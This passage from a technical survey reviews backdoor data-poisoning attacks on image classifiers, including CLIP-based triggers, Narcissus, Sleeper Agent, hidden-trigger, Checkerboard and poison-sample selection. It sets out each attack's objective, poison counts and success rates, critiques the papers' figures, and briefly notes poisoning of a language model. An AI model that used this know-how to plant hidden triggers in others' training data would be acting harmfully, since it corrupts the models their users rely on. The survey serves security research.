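The numerator is large when CLIP gives similar vectors to two different pictures with the trigger, and the denominator is small when adding the trigger to a picture changes its vector a lot. Before optimisation, when δ is zero, the denominator is exactly 1 and the loss is minus the similarity of two unrelated photographs, perhaps −0.5. If the pattern raises the similarity between the two triggered pictures to 0.8 and lowers each one's similarity to its original to 0.6, the loss falls to about −1.33. The ideal pattern would completely override the content,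 so that a frog and a truck with the trigger had nearly the same vector.

Comparing the two triggers is a rough test of whether training enlarges an existing flaw. A CLIP-UAP pattern already pushes predictions towards the target class, at least for CLIP, while a CLIP-CFA pattern is conspicuous but favours no particular class. If universal perturbations are efficient because of this existing push, CLIP-UAP should do clearly better than CLIP-CFA.

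### Results when every class is within reach

Li and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-50, which is 50 classes they drew at random from ImageNet. The victim models were VGG-16, ResNet-18 (except on ImageNet-50) and MobileNet-V2, a compact network for small devices. Each result is the mean of five runs.

The number-constrained attack on CIFAR-100 used 750 poisoned samples, or 1.5% of the training set. With VGG-16 as the victim model, the CLIP triggers had higher attack success rates (0.984 for CLIP-UAP and 0.988 for CLIP-CFA) than BadNets (0.878) and Blended (0.825).

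CLIP-UAP and CLIP-CFA performed almost equally well, which gives no sign that a trigger works better if it already pushes images towards the target class. However, both scores were so close to 1 that a difference could hardly have shown. When the poisoned samples are varied, a pattern that any image network responds strongly to seems to be enough.

Benign accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all the attacks and networks, was between 0.717 and 0.720 for every trigger, with or without CLIP-CFE. Li and colleagues conclude that their methods do not harm it. But the table has no row for a model trained on clean data, so it shows only that the CLIP triggers reduce accuracy no more than BadNets does.

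CLIP-CFE raised the ASR for most triggers, datasets and networks. On MobileNet-V2, however, the two CLIP triggers had a slightly higher ASR without it in the domain-constrained attack on CIFAR-100, and so did CLIP-UAP in the number-constrained attack on ImageNet-50. An attacker therefore cannot count on CLIP-CFE to raise the ASR.

Li and colleagues ran several smaller experiments to check whether the ranking of the triggers depends on the set-up. They combined constraints, for example by taking 500 poisoned samples from a single wrong class and drawing half of them from another domain. They also used other versions of CLIP, attacked a small vision transformer, which has a different design from the three convolutional networks, and tested the triggers on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The CLIP triggers outperformed BadNets and Blended in all these experiments.

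The poisoning rates for the flower and transformer tests are both given as 5% in the paper's text but 1% in its figure captions. Based on the poison counts, the flower test used 5% (307 of 6,140 images) and the transformer test used 1% (500 of 50,000). The flower result is therefore weaker evidence of efficiency than its caption suggests.

### The clean-label gains

The paper's most impressive gains come from the clean-label attack. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, CLIP-CFE improved the attack success rate by 187% for BadNets, 150% for Blended, 110% for CLIP-UAP and 229% for CLIP-CFA. These gains are relative, and the paper shows the underlying rates only in a plot, without exact values.

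The reported improvements limit how high the starting ASRs could have been. A rate that rises by 187% becomes 2.87 times as large, and since no ASR can exceed 1, BadNets must have started at 0.35 or less. The same calculation gives at most 0.40 for Blended, 0.48 for CLIP-UAP and 0.30 for CLIP-CFA. The true values may have been much lower, because a rise from 0.05 to just over 0.14 is also an improvement of 187%.

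In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe the clean-label success rates as poor for both the baselines and the new methods. They also report that raising the noise budget from 8/255 to 16/255 improved the clean-label success rate by more than 500%, which is more than a sixfold increase. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the attack must have worked on fewer than one in six triggered images in at least some clean-label tests at 8/255. The paper also lists as a limitation that its methods do little to improve clean-label attacks when the poisoning rate is low.

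The poisoning rate in these tests was not low. The 500 poisoned samples on CIFAR-100 make up the whole target class. On ImageNet-50, Li and colleagues poisoned 1,296 images. They give the size of that training set as 60,000 images, or 1,200 per class, but they also state that 1,296 is 2% of it, which implies a total of 64,800 and an average of 1,296 per class. They left most of the target class unpoisoned only on CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 1,000 of 5,000 images. On the other two datasets, an attacker who poisons each image once cannot raise the ASR by poisoning more, because no target-class images are left.

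The paper does not say outright whether the poisoned samples replaced their originals or were added alongside them. If they replaced them, the training set had no clean examples of the target class. However, the training objective covers the full clean set plus the poisoned set, and a footnote attributes the weakness of clean-label attacks to the clean target-class images that remain. Both suggest that the poisoned samples were added. In that case, half of the enlarged target class was poisoned, and the training set also contained the clean original of every poisoned fish image, with the same label.

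Benign accuracy points weakly in the same direction. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class in place, the network failed on that class as soon as the trigger was missing. On ImageNet-50, failing on one class of 50 would lower the average by about 1.6 points. With CLIP-CFA and CLIP-CFE together, VGG-16 reached 0.786 after the clean-label attack and 0.789 after the dirty-label one, a much smaller difference. (The evidence is weak because an attack that mostly fails leaves the network relying on the content anyway, whichever way the attacker added the samples.)

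Adding poisoned copies alongside the clean originals would make the experiment less like the scenario it represents. A contributor who uploaded each photograph twice, once clean and once with faint noise, would leave hundreds of near-identical pairs in the collection. Routine removal of near-duplicates might then remove much of the poison too. In a dirty-label attack, the two copies would even have different labels.

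### How faint the changes are

If doubling the budget doubles the noise's strength without changing its shape, the squared error quadruples and the peak signal-to-noise ratio drops by about 6 decibels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a budget of 16/255 makes the attack less stealthy. They call this a minor trade-off that was also made in earlier attacks, but how minor it is depends on how closely anyone inspects the images.

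At 8/255 their image-similarity figures are mixed. On ImageNet-50, in the number-constrained attack, the signal-to-noise ratio was 33.1 for CLIP-UAP and 32.7 for CLIP-CFA, slightly better than BadNets and far better than Blended. Structural similarity was 0.719 and 0.707, the two lowest scores among the four triggers. Li and colleagues still consider their images more natural-looking than the baselines. They support this with example pictures, which are weaker evidence than a test with human inspectors.

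Their claim that CLIP-CFE barely increases visibility is harder to accept. According to the same table, adding the erasing noise left the signal-to-noise ratio of CLIP-UAP at 33.1 and raised its structural similarity from 0.719 to 0.843, but extra noise should make an image less like its original. Adding a second pattern that is about as strong as the trigger and unrelated to it would double the squared error and lower the ratio by about 3 decibels.

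The BadNets rows show the same thing more clearly. Structural similarity is 0.995 both with and without the noise, although the patch covers one spot and the noise covers the whole picture. The comparison most likely leaves out the erasing noise and measures only the trigger, either because it starts from images that already contain the noise or because it uses test images, which never receive it.

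The poisoned training images, the ones a suspicious victim would inspect, differ more from their originals than the table indicates. The 8/255 budget applies separately to the erasing noise and the CLIP trigger, so together they can change a pixel by up to 16/255.

### When CLIP does not know the subject

CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, and Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the methods may not carry over to subjects such as medical scans or satellite photographs. They tested satellite photographs using the UCM images, with "agricultural" land as the target class (the baseline results appear above). They tried CLIP at two budgets, and also a version of CLIP that others had fine-tuned on satellite images.

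The table gives the ASR when all the poisoned samples come from a single wrong class. The rows without erasing are constant for BadNets and Blended because those triggers don't use CLIP.

| Trigger | Erasing noise | CLIP, ε = 8/255 | CLIP, ε = 16/255 | Satellite model, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | No | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| BadNets | Yes | 0.661 | 0.791 | 0.837 |
| Blended | No | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
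| Blended | Yes | 0.338 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-UAP | No | 0.722 | 0.783 | 0.823 |
| CLIP-UAP | Yes | 0.719 | 0.824 | 0.865 |
| CLIP-CFA | No | 0.585 | 0.713 | 0.735 |
| CLIP-CFA | Yes | 0.717 | 0.805 | 0.833 |

With ordinary CLIP and the usual budget, erasing barely helped for three of the four triggers. It lowered the BadNets result from 0.692 to 0.661, but this drop could be chance, since the test set has only about 1,000 images outside the target class and the paper does not report how much the five runs varied. The lack of any real gain still suggests that noise which confuses CLIP about satellite images does little to confuse a network that has learned to classify them.

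The satellite model raised BadNets with erasing to 0.837 without increasing the budget. It also beat ordinary CLIP with twice the budget for every trigger with erasing, both in this test and in the number-constrained version. An attacker gains more from a model specialized for the subject than from being allowed to make larger changes.

The attack therefore still needs relevant data, but someone else has gathered it and published a model trained on it. The better that model covers the victim's subject, the better the attack works. Li and colleagues suggest using a medical version of CLIP for medical images, but they did not test one. If the victim has an unusual private task and no public model covers anything similar, these results give little reason to expect the attack to do better than the plain patch.

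Without erasing, the CLIP triggers lost even their advantage over the plain patch when the poisoned samples came from all classes. BadNets alone reached 0.916, compared with 0.860 for CLIP-UAP and 0.898 for CLIP-CFA with ordinary CLIP at 8/255. With erasing, the two CLIP triggers reached 0.962 and 0.961.

The CIFAR-100 tie left open whether pointing the trigger towards the target class helps. On the satellite data, with a single source class and no erasing, CLIP-UAP beat CLIP-CFA by 14 points at 8/255, so pointing towards the target class may help when the poisoned samples lack variety. With erasing, the two methods were almost equal (0.719 against 0.717).

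CLIP-CFE is meant to work by reducing entanglement. If it does, it should help most when all the poisoned samples share the same content. The same numbers fit this prediction when the gain is measured in points. With the satellite model, erasing added 15 points to BadNets and 20 to Blended in the single-class attack, compared with 4 and 11 when all classes were available.

But the unrestricted attacks had less room to improve. Erasing removed 47% of BadNets' failures in the single-class attack and 43% in the unrestricted one. For Blended, it removed 29% and 52%, respectively. These percentages show no consistent sign that erasing helps more where entanglement should be worse. It may make the trigger easier to learn in any setting by weakening whatever competes with it.

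### Computing cost and the missing comparison

None of this takes much computation. On an A100, a standard data-centre processor, preparing 500 poisoned samples took about one minute with CLIP-UAP or CLIP-CFA, and about two with erasing added. Preparing 2,000 took about four and eight minutes respectively, so the time grows in proportion to the number of poisoned samples. Erasing alone takes about a ninth of a second per image.

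A universal perturbation made with an ordinary proxy took slightly less time, 0.7 minutes for 500 samples. The figure is so small that it seems to leave out training the proxy, which would probably be the largest part of the attacker's computation. An attacker who uses CLIP avoids this training because OpenAI has already done it.

Li and colleagues compared their triggers only with BadNets and Blended, reasoning that stronger attacks typically require the full training set. Neither baseline optimises its trigger, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from CLIP and how much from optimisation itself. A data-constrained attacker could also optimise a trigger against a public ImageNet classifier or a small network trained on whatever data is within reach. In the number-constrained case, where the accessible data can be plentiful and has the same distribution as the rest of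 the training set, the small network might do just as well as CLIP. Optimising the same kind of perturbation against each of the three models would show how much of the gain depends on CLIP.

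## Triggers for clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, the model doesn't need the trigger to fit the poisoned images, because their ordinary content already predicts their label. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) measured how much this weakens the attack. It poisoned 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the BadNets patch. The ASR was 88.1% when the images came from other classes and carried the wrong label, but only 2.6% when they came from the target class. For Blended, the two figures were 78.0% and 1.4%.

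Poisoning far more of the target class eventually works. With 70% of the class poisoned, both triggers passed 90%, but accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%. Every other class stayed above 89%, so a victim who compares the classes would notice the drop.

Researchers have tried to overcome this difficulty by weakening the ordinary content of the poisoned images, making those images affect the network like triggered images from other classes, and choosing a trigger that the network learns more easily. The methods differ in how much the attacker must know, from the victim's whole training set to almost nothing.

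### Making the target class harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues call their attacks label-consistent. They alter each target-class image so that a network has trouble classifying it but a person does not, then add the corner patch. At test time, the attacker adds only the patch.

One version uses a generative adversarial network, a model G that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The attacker finds the z₁ that best reproduces an image from the target class and the z₂ that best reproduces an image from another class, and generates a picture from a point between them:

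x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

At τ = 0.2, the value Turner and colleagues settled on, a bird picks up traces of, say, a horse. (Their printed formula has τ and 1 − τ the other way round, which would make the picture mostly horse. Their example pictures follow the order given here.)

The other version adds adversarial noise. The attacker takes a proxy model with parameters θ and looks for the nearby image x′ on which the proxy does worst:

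maximise ℓ(f(x′; θ), k), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300 for pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each one by about 5.4.

With 75 poisoned samples, the noise attack exceeded a 50% attack success rate for five of the ten target classes. Plain patches on correctly labelled images had no effect with fewer than 300 poisoned samples. Stronger noise or more interpolation raised the success rate further, but the images no longer looked like their labelled classes.

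Adversarial noise worked better than interpolation, especially when the attacker could make large changes. Turner and colleagues suggest that interpolated images are blurry and have few clear features, so a network can classify them with only a weak link between the patch and the target class. That link then fails on a sharp photograph of a truck. Adversarial noise adds features of a wrong class, so the network must learn to rely on the patch despite those features. A test with random noise fits this explanation. Adding a little to the poisoned images helped the attack, but adding enough to destroy their content made it fail.

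If this explanation is right, the CLIP-based erasing described in the last section may be less useful to the attacker than noise that pushes an image towards a wrong class, because erasing doesn't push it towards any particular class. Comparing the two kinds of noise at the same budget would test this.

Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training, which gives better evidence than heat maps that the network relies on the trigger. With the patch in place, the loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without the patch, it stayed high to the end of training even though the network classified ordinary test images well, so the network had learned to recognise the poisoned images by the patch.

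The result with 75 samples came from conditions that favour the attacker, with a fully visible patch and a victim who trains without data augmentation. Augmentation, which is standard practice, shows the network randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. It made the one-corner patch almost useless but strengthened the attack when the patch was in all four corners, perhaps because it makes the ordinary task harder. With augmentation and a faint four-corner patch, the attack needed at least 300 poisoned samples. The attacker could still use a full-strength patch at test time, and it succeeded on nearly all images whenever the faint patch had succeeded on more than 20%.

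The attacker needs images from all the classes to train the proxy, but only from the two classes being mixed for the generative network. The least demanding variant needs no model and blends each poisoned image with a picture from another dataset. It was weaker than the generative version but better than plain patches.

### Imitating triggered images from other classes

A network easily learns a trigger from mislabelled pictures, such as a warplane with the trigger added and the label "bulldog". In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) searched for pictures that look like bulldogs to a person but have features inside the network that resemble those of a warplane with the trigger, so that the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

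Let h(x) be the list of values that an inner layer of the network computes for image x, t a clean image from the target class, and s̃ an image from another class, called the source class, with the patch on it. The poisoned image z solves

minimise ‖h(z) − h(s̃)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of t

The later layers receive only h(z). Since h(z) is close to the features of triggered warplanes and z is labeled "bulldog", training moves the boundary between the two classes until that region falls on the bulldog side. New triggered warplanes also fall in that region, so the network classifies them as bulldogs.

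A poisoned image z made from one triggered image s̃ would work only for that warplane with the patch in that place. Saha and colleagues therefore optimise a set of poisoned images together. At each step they draw new source images, put the patch at random positions, pair each poisoned image with the nearest triggered one, and reduce the distance within each pair. Preparing 100 images took about five minutes on one GPU.

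In their main tests, the victim takes AlexNet, an older convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trains only its last layer to tell two classes apart. The attacker adds 100 poisoned images to the 800 clean ones in the target class, with ε at 16/255. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. With only two classes every error counts as a success for the attacker, so the ASR was 56.3%. A BadNets attack with wrong labels reached 57.6% with the same number of poisoned samples. With 400 poisoned samples, the figures were 78.6% and 77.7%. Correct labels and a hidden trigger thus cost the attacker almost nothing here. (Saha and colleagues describe 100 poisoned images as 12.5% of the target data and 400 as 33%. The first figure is a share of the clean images and the second a share of the enlarged class, on which base 100 images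 are 11%.)

This parity depends on the frozen layers. The attacker must know the network that computes h, and h must stay the same while the victim trains. When the poison targeted an earlier layer and the victim retrained all three final layers from scratch, the ASR fell from 49.6% to 35.4%.

The attack also works best when the triggered images all come from one source class. In a task with 20 classes and 400 poisoned samples, it succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images from a single class chosen by the attacker, but on only 30.7% when the images could come from any class. Saha and colleagues point out that a small set of poisoned images cannot easily resemble triggered images from every class.

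A victim who trains a network from random parameters ends up with different inner layers from those the attacker matched, and the attack fails. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, match gradients instead of features. The gradient of the loss tells the optimiser how to change the parameters. Let g₁ be the average gradient on the poisoned images with their correct label, and g₂ the average gradient on triggered source images labelled as the target class. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

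1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. When they point the same way, each training step on the poisoned bulldogs also moves the network towards classifying triggered warplanes as bulldogs, even though the victim's data contain no triggered warplanes.

Gradients depend on a network's current parameters, and the attacker can compute them only on a proxy. A proxy trained on clean data differs from the victim's network, which will be trained on the poisoned data. Souri and colleagues therefore pause the optimisation at intervals, four times in their main tests, to retrain the proxy on the current poisoned data. They also choose the target-class images with the largest gradients, as discussed later under sample selection. Together, the two additions raised the success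 rate by more than 250%.

On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and ε at 16/255, the ASR rose from 24.7% with 50 poisoned samples to 49.8% with 100, 72.5% with 250 and 85.3% with 500. These rates count only triggered images from the chosen source class, so they are not comparable to an ordinary ASR. The proxy had the same architecture as the victim's network but different initial parameters. Souri and colleagues also report success on ImageNet and against victim networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

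Sleeper Agent puts no patch in the training data, and the attacker can use any patch as the trigger. However, the attacker needs the victim's whole training set to train the proxy and triggered images of the source class to compute g₂, and a contributor who holds only one class has neither.

### Pointing the trigger at the target class

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks to the triggers those attacks used. If the target class is "bird", for example, a coloured patch has nothing to do with the class, so the network needs many examples to learn to associate the two. Their own attack, Narcissus, computes a trigger that makes images of birds look even more typical of their class.

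The objective is the same as for a universal adversarial perturbation, except that it sums only over images that already belong to the target class. The trigger δ therefore pushes those images further into their own class, rather than pushing images of other classes, such as frogs and trucks, across a boundary into it. Zeng and colleagues argue that this direction depends mostly on where the target images lie and much less on the boundaries with other classes, which the attacker knows nothing about.

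Narcissus has four stages:

1. The attacker trains a proxy f on public images of a related kind that share no class with the victim's data, and then trains it for five more epochs on target-class images.
2. The attacker optimises δ on the target-class images.
3. The attacker adds δ to a few randomly chosen target-class images and leaves their labels alone.
4. At test time, the attacker multiplies δ by three before adding it to an image.

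The extra training in the first stage helps only if it is brief. With the full number of optimisation steps for the trigger, a proxy trained only on public images gave an ASR of 85.9% on CIFAR-10. Five epochs on the target class raised this to 97.4%, but fifteen lowered it to 83.8%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Once the proxy classifies every target image with almost full confidence, the loss is near zero and optimising δ can hardly reduce it further.

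The experiments used ResNet-18 and three datasets, with ε set to 16/255. On CIFAR-10, with public images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, 25 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 97.4%. On PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, poisoning 3 of 12,454 images gave an ASR of 99.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker used another public collection for the proxy, poisoning 50 of 100,000 images gave an ASR of 85.8%.

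The poisoning rates in the abstract, 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, hold for CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so 50 poisoned samples are 10% of its target class.

No other clean-label attack in the comparison exceeded 6% on any of the three datasets, but those attacks normally use more poisoned samples, so the dirty-label results are more informative. BadNets and Blended with wrong labels both stayed below 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, and scored 0% and 30.2%, respectively, on PubFig. With so few poisoned samples, a good trigger helped the attacker more than the freedom to change labels.

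The proxy doesn't have to resemble the victim's network. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine proxy-victim pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, and the lowest ASR was 82.1%. The architecture that classified best also made the best proxy, whichever architecture the victim used.

Comparisons of these rates with others need to account for the tripled trigger, which changes pixels by up to 48/255 at test time. The test-time strength of Blended made a large difference in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Tripling may be reasonable, since people probably look at test inputs less closely than at training data, but the 16/255 budget then applies only to the poisoned samples.

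### The physical test of Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack through a camera. A faint pattern over a whole image cannot work this way, so they optimised a small square instead, 8×8 pixels in a 64×64 image. During the optimisation they randomly moved it, rotated it and shifted its colours, so that it would still work from other angles and in other light. They placed it on 50 Tiny-ImageNet pictures of bullfrogs and trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned set. They then displayed the square on a phone next to real objects, this time without magnifying it.

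The network classified the scene as a bullfrog when the square appeared. Zeng and colleagues had also poisoned two other networks, one with a white square and one with a square of random noise, but neither responded to its trigger. They show these results in a video and some screenshots, and give no success rate across different objects, distances or lighting conditions. They call the result robust, but a demonstration of this kind can't support that claim. It does show that a physical clean-label attack is possible with 50 poisoned samples, at least for a trigger on a bright screen.

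### Training the trigger and the proxy in turn

Narcissus optimises its trigger against a proxy trained only on clean data, so it has the mismatch that Souri and colleagues reduced by retraining. COMBAT (2024) alternates between training a proxy and training a network that generates the trigger. According to *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), both attacks are more effective than earlier ones because they use a proxy to optimise the trigger or its generator.

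The available success rates for COMBAT come from a competing paper, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). On CIFAR-10, COMBAT reached an ASR of 92.2% in its published configuration with 500 poisoned samples, but only 6.1% with 20 samples and changes of at most 10/255. On IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 57.7% with 520 samples and changes of at most 16/255, the best result among the older attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

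### A trigger fixed before seeing any data

Yang and colleagues use no proxy at all. Their trigger, Checkerboard, makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and slightly darker in a checkerboard pattern. It is the same for every dataset, and the attacker needs images only to add the trigger to them.

They derive the pattern from a measure of how far a trigger separates triggered images from clean ones. Adding the pattern δ with strength α shifts the average image by αδ and leaves the spread of the images unchanged. The Fisher discriminant ratio compares the squared distance between two averages with the spread around them, measured along whichever direction separates the two groups best. For this shift, it works out as

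(α²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together across natural images. The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions in which natural images hardly vary. If images have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the same shift counts a hundred times as much along the second.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general fact about photographs, that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They also require the same pattern in the red, green and blue channels. If gᵢ is the value of the pattern at pixel i, between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise becomes

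λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum runs over all pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A 2×2 image has four such pairs. A uniform pattern scores 4β. Stripes differ across two pairs and score 8λ + 4β, and a checkerboard differs across all four and scores 16λ + 4β. On a grid of any size, the checkerboard gives every pair the largest possible difference, so only it and its negative reach the maximum, whatever the values of λ and β.

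Yang and colleagues say that the proof concerns this score and doesn't show whether a network learns the pattern. They tested that by comparing eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned samples at 10/255. The checkerboard did best, at 95.7%.

The score explains the rest of the ranking poorly. On a 32×32 image, exactly half of the neighbouring pixel pairs differ for horizontal and vertical stripes, about half for random black and white dots, and 48% for a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks. Their scores are therefore nearly equal, but the success rates were 84.0% for vertical stripes, 58.4% for horizontal stripes, 33.9% for the checkerboard and 4.2% for random dots. Regularity probably matters too. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so one filter can detect a repeating pattern anywhere, while random dots look different in every place.

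A more basic problem is that the separability argument does not explain why matching the colour channels matters so much. Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from all 50,000 training images and searched for the pattern with the highest original ratio. This pattern, another of the eight, achieved only 10.2%, but the same procedure gave 93.5% when they required the three colour channels to match. The search finds only a local optimum, though, and errors in the estimate of Σ may have hurt the unconstrained pattern more. The derivation is best read as a good way to find a candidate, which the experiments then confirmed.

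### How much of the target class Checkerboard needs

Yang and colleagues emphasise the low poisoning rates over the whole training set, but the rates within the target class are higher. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned samples are 0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class. On CelebA-8, a dataset of faces in eight classes, 20 samples are 0.012% of the training set and 0.04% of the target class, and they gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. On CIFAR-100, 50 samples are 0.1% of the training set but 10% of the target class, and they gave an ASR of 96.4%.

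IN-100 is much harder to attack. The attack reached an ASR of 83.8% with a stronger trigger, at 16/255, and 520 samples, which made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 samples, or 35% of the class, the ASR was only 59.2%. An attacker would need to control a large part of the victim's data for that class.

Poisoning 40% of a class could also reduce accuracy on that class, as plain triggers did in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. Yang and colleagues measure only overall accuracy, which fell from 70.3% to 69.9%. If the test set has equally many images per class and the whole drop came from the target class, accuracy on that class would have fallen by 40 points. The drop may just as well be chance, but we cannot rule out damage that a victim would notice from overall accuracy alone.

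The attack's success rate also depends on the victim's architecture. With 20 samples on CIFAR-10, it was between 89% and 99% for four convolutional networks, but 50.2% and 35.8% for two transformers trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides. Their results on IN-100 favour this explanation over the idea that convolutional filters pick up the pattern easily, since Swin-T, a transformer already trained on ImageNet, reached 79.2%, close to the 82.1% of a convolutional network trained the same way.

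### Checkerboard against Narcissus

Yang and colleagues compared Checkerboard and Narcissus using the same poison counts, target class and limit on the change to training images. They gave Narcissus a proxy model with the victim's architecture. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 95.7% for Checkerboard and 0.5% for Narcissus. The respective figures were 96.4% and 11.4% on CIFAR-100, 100% and 8.3% on CelebA-8, and 83.8% and 10.3% on IN-100. Making both triggers 50% stronger at test time raised Narcissus's ASR to at most 25.5%.

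The CIFAR-10 figure is far below the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues report under different conditions. They used 25 poisoned samples instead of 20, a budget of 16/255 instead of 10/255, another target class and twice as many training epochs, and they tripled the trigger at test time. The smaller budget alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because they still measured about 31% with a budget of only 2/255.

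The discrepancy also appears in a second experiment, in which Yang and colleagues ran the older attacks in their published configurations with 500 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10. Narcissus reached 50.1%, about half of the original result, which used a twentieth as many samples. Sleeper Agent reached 61.3%, compared with 85.3% in the original work. The label-consistent attack reached 23.1%, although Turner and colleagues had passed 50% for half of the classes with 75 samples. Differences in target classes and training could account for some of this. Still, these three attacks did worse in a competitor's tests than in the original work, so the size of Checkerboard's lead needs independent confirmation.

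Checkerboard's success is easier to accept, since Yang and colleagues repeated the attack for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and found success rates between 90% and 97%. This result also casts doubt on Zeng and colleagues' explanation of Narcissus. A checkerboard is no more related to birds than a coloured patch is, and a clean network assigned only 5.2% of images with the pattern to the target class. If such a trigger works with 20 samples, a trigger doesn't have to point towards the target class. The near-tie between the two CLIP triggers on CIFAR-100 suggested the same. The efficient triggers may simply have in common that networks detect them easily and ordinary photographs seldom contain anything like them.

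Checkerboard was also far faster. It took less than a tenth of a second to prepare the poisoned samples, while the attacks that require training or optimisation generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

### The attacks side by side

The table uses CIFAR-10 results except for the hidden-trigger attack, whose figures come from the 20-class ImageNet task. The third column gives percentages of the target class and of the whole training set. Three marks show which success rates are not comparable with the others. Rates marked * count only images from one chosen source class, those marked † were measured with a stronger trigger than the one used in training, and those marked ‡ come from Yang and colleagues instead of the attack's original paper.

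| Attack | Data and proxy needed | Poisoned samples | ASR | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, adversarial noise | Images from all classes; proxy | 75 (1.5%; 0.15%) | Above 50% for half of the target classes | Slight noise and a plainly visible patch |
| Hidden trigger | Target and source classes; the victim's own feature layers | 400 (about 27%; 2%) | 69.3%* | Changes up to 16/255 in training; visible patch at test time |
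| Sleeper Agent | Whole training set; proxy, retrained repeatedly | 500 (10%; 1%) | 85.3%* | Changes up to 16/255 in training; visible patch at test time |
| Narcissus | Target class and related public images; proxy | 25 (0.5%; 0.05%) | 97.4%† | Up to 16/255 in training, 48/255 at test time |
| COMBAT | Training images; proxy, trained in turn with the trigger generator | 20 (0.4%; 0.04%) | 6.1%‡ | Up to 10/255 |
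| Checkerboard | Target-class images to carry the trigger; no proxy | 20 (0.4%; 0.04%) | 95.7% | Up to 10/255 |

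## Choosing which samples to poison when labels can be changed

The attackers in the last two sections improved the trigger or the poisoned images, and most of them picked those images at random. An attacker who can change labels and read the whole training set can also use fewer poisoned samples by choosing more carefully which images receive an ordinary trigger.

### The selection problem

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, stated the choice as an optimisation problem. Suppose the attacker made a poisoned version of every training image, with the trigger added and the label changed to the target class. Call this set of candidates Q. Only P of them will go into the training data, and the attacker wants the subset U that solves

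maximise ASR(Θ_U), over all U ⊂ Q with |U| = P

Here Θ_U denotes the network's parameters after training on the clean data and U. A constraint keeps benign accuracy above a chosen level.

Finding the best set of images to poison would mean training a network for every possible set. CIFAR-10 has 45,000 images outside the target class, and there are about 5 × 10⁷⁴ ways to choose just 20 of them. Scoring each image separately and adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem exactly, because the value of one image depends on the others. For example, poisoning two nearly identical frog images is probably little more effective than poisoning one. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's training settings or future test images, so every practical method solves a substitute problem.

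One alternative is to build the poisoned set one image at a time, using a simpler model in place of the network. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) uses kernel regression, for which a formula gives the effect of adding one more poisoned sample. The attacker can then try every triggered candidate at each step without retraining.

Random choice was the default because it needs no model and no computation. It treats all candidates as equally useful, which matters more when fewer samples are poisoned. When Xia and colleagues drew ten random sets for each of four target classes on CIFAR-10, the best set beat the average by only about one percentage point. Results varied more in *Diversity Matters*, where five runs of a BadNets attack with only 23 randomly chosen samples on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had a mean ASR of 68% and a standard deviation of almost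 15 points, though some of that spread comes from randomness in training.

The spread can be even wider in language models. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% for poison sets of the same size in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model. That range covers three backdoor settings, so the spread within any one of them may be smaller.

### Keeping the samples that the network forgets

Earlier research on ordinary training found that the images a network keeps forgetting matter most for the boundary between classes. Xia and colleagues asked whether the same holds for poisoned samples. They recorded a forgetting event whenever the network assigned a poisoned sample to the target class at one point in training and to another class at the next. With 2,500 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 never forgot 66.1% of them, forgot 17.0% once and 16.9% at least twice.

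They then removed poisoned samples and retrained the network. Removing samples at random lowered the ASR from the start. When they removed the least forgotten samples first, the ASR hardly changed until 40% were gone, began to drop between 40% and 60%, and fell quickly only after 60%, when they began removing samples that the network had forgotten during training. The never-forgotten samples are therefore largely redundant, but removing enough of them still lowers the ASR.

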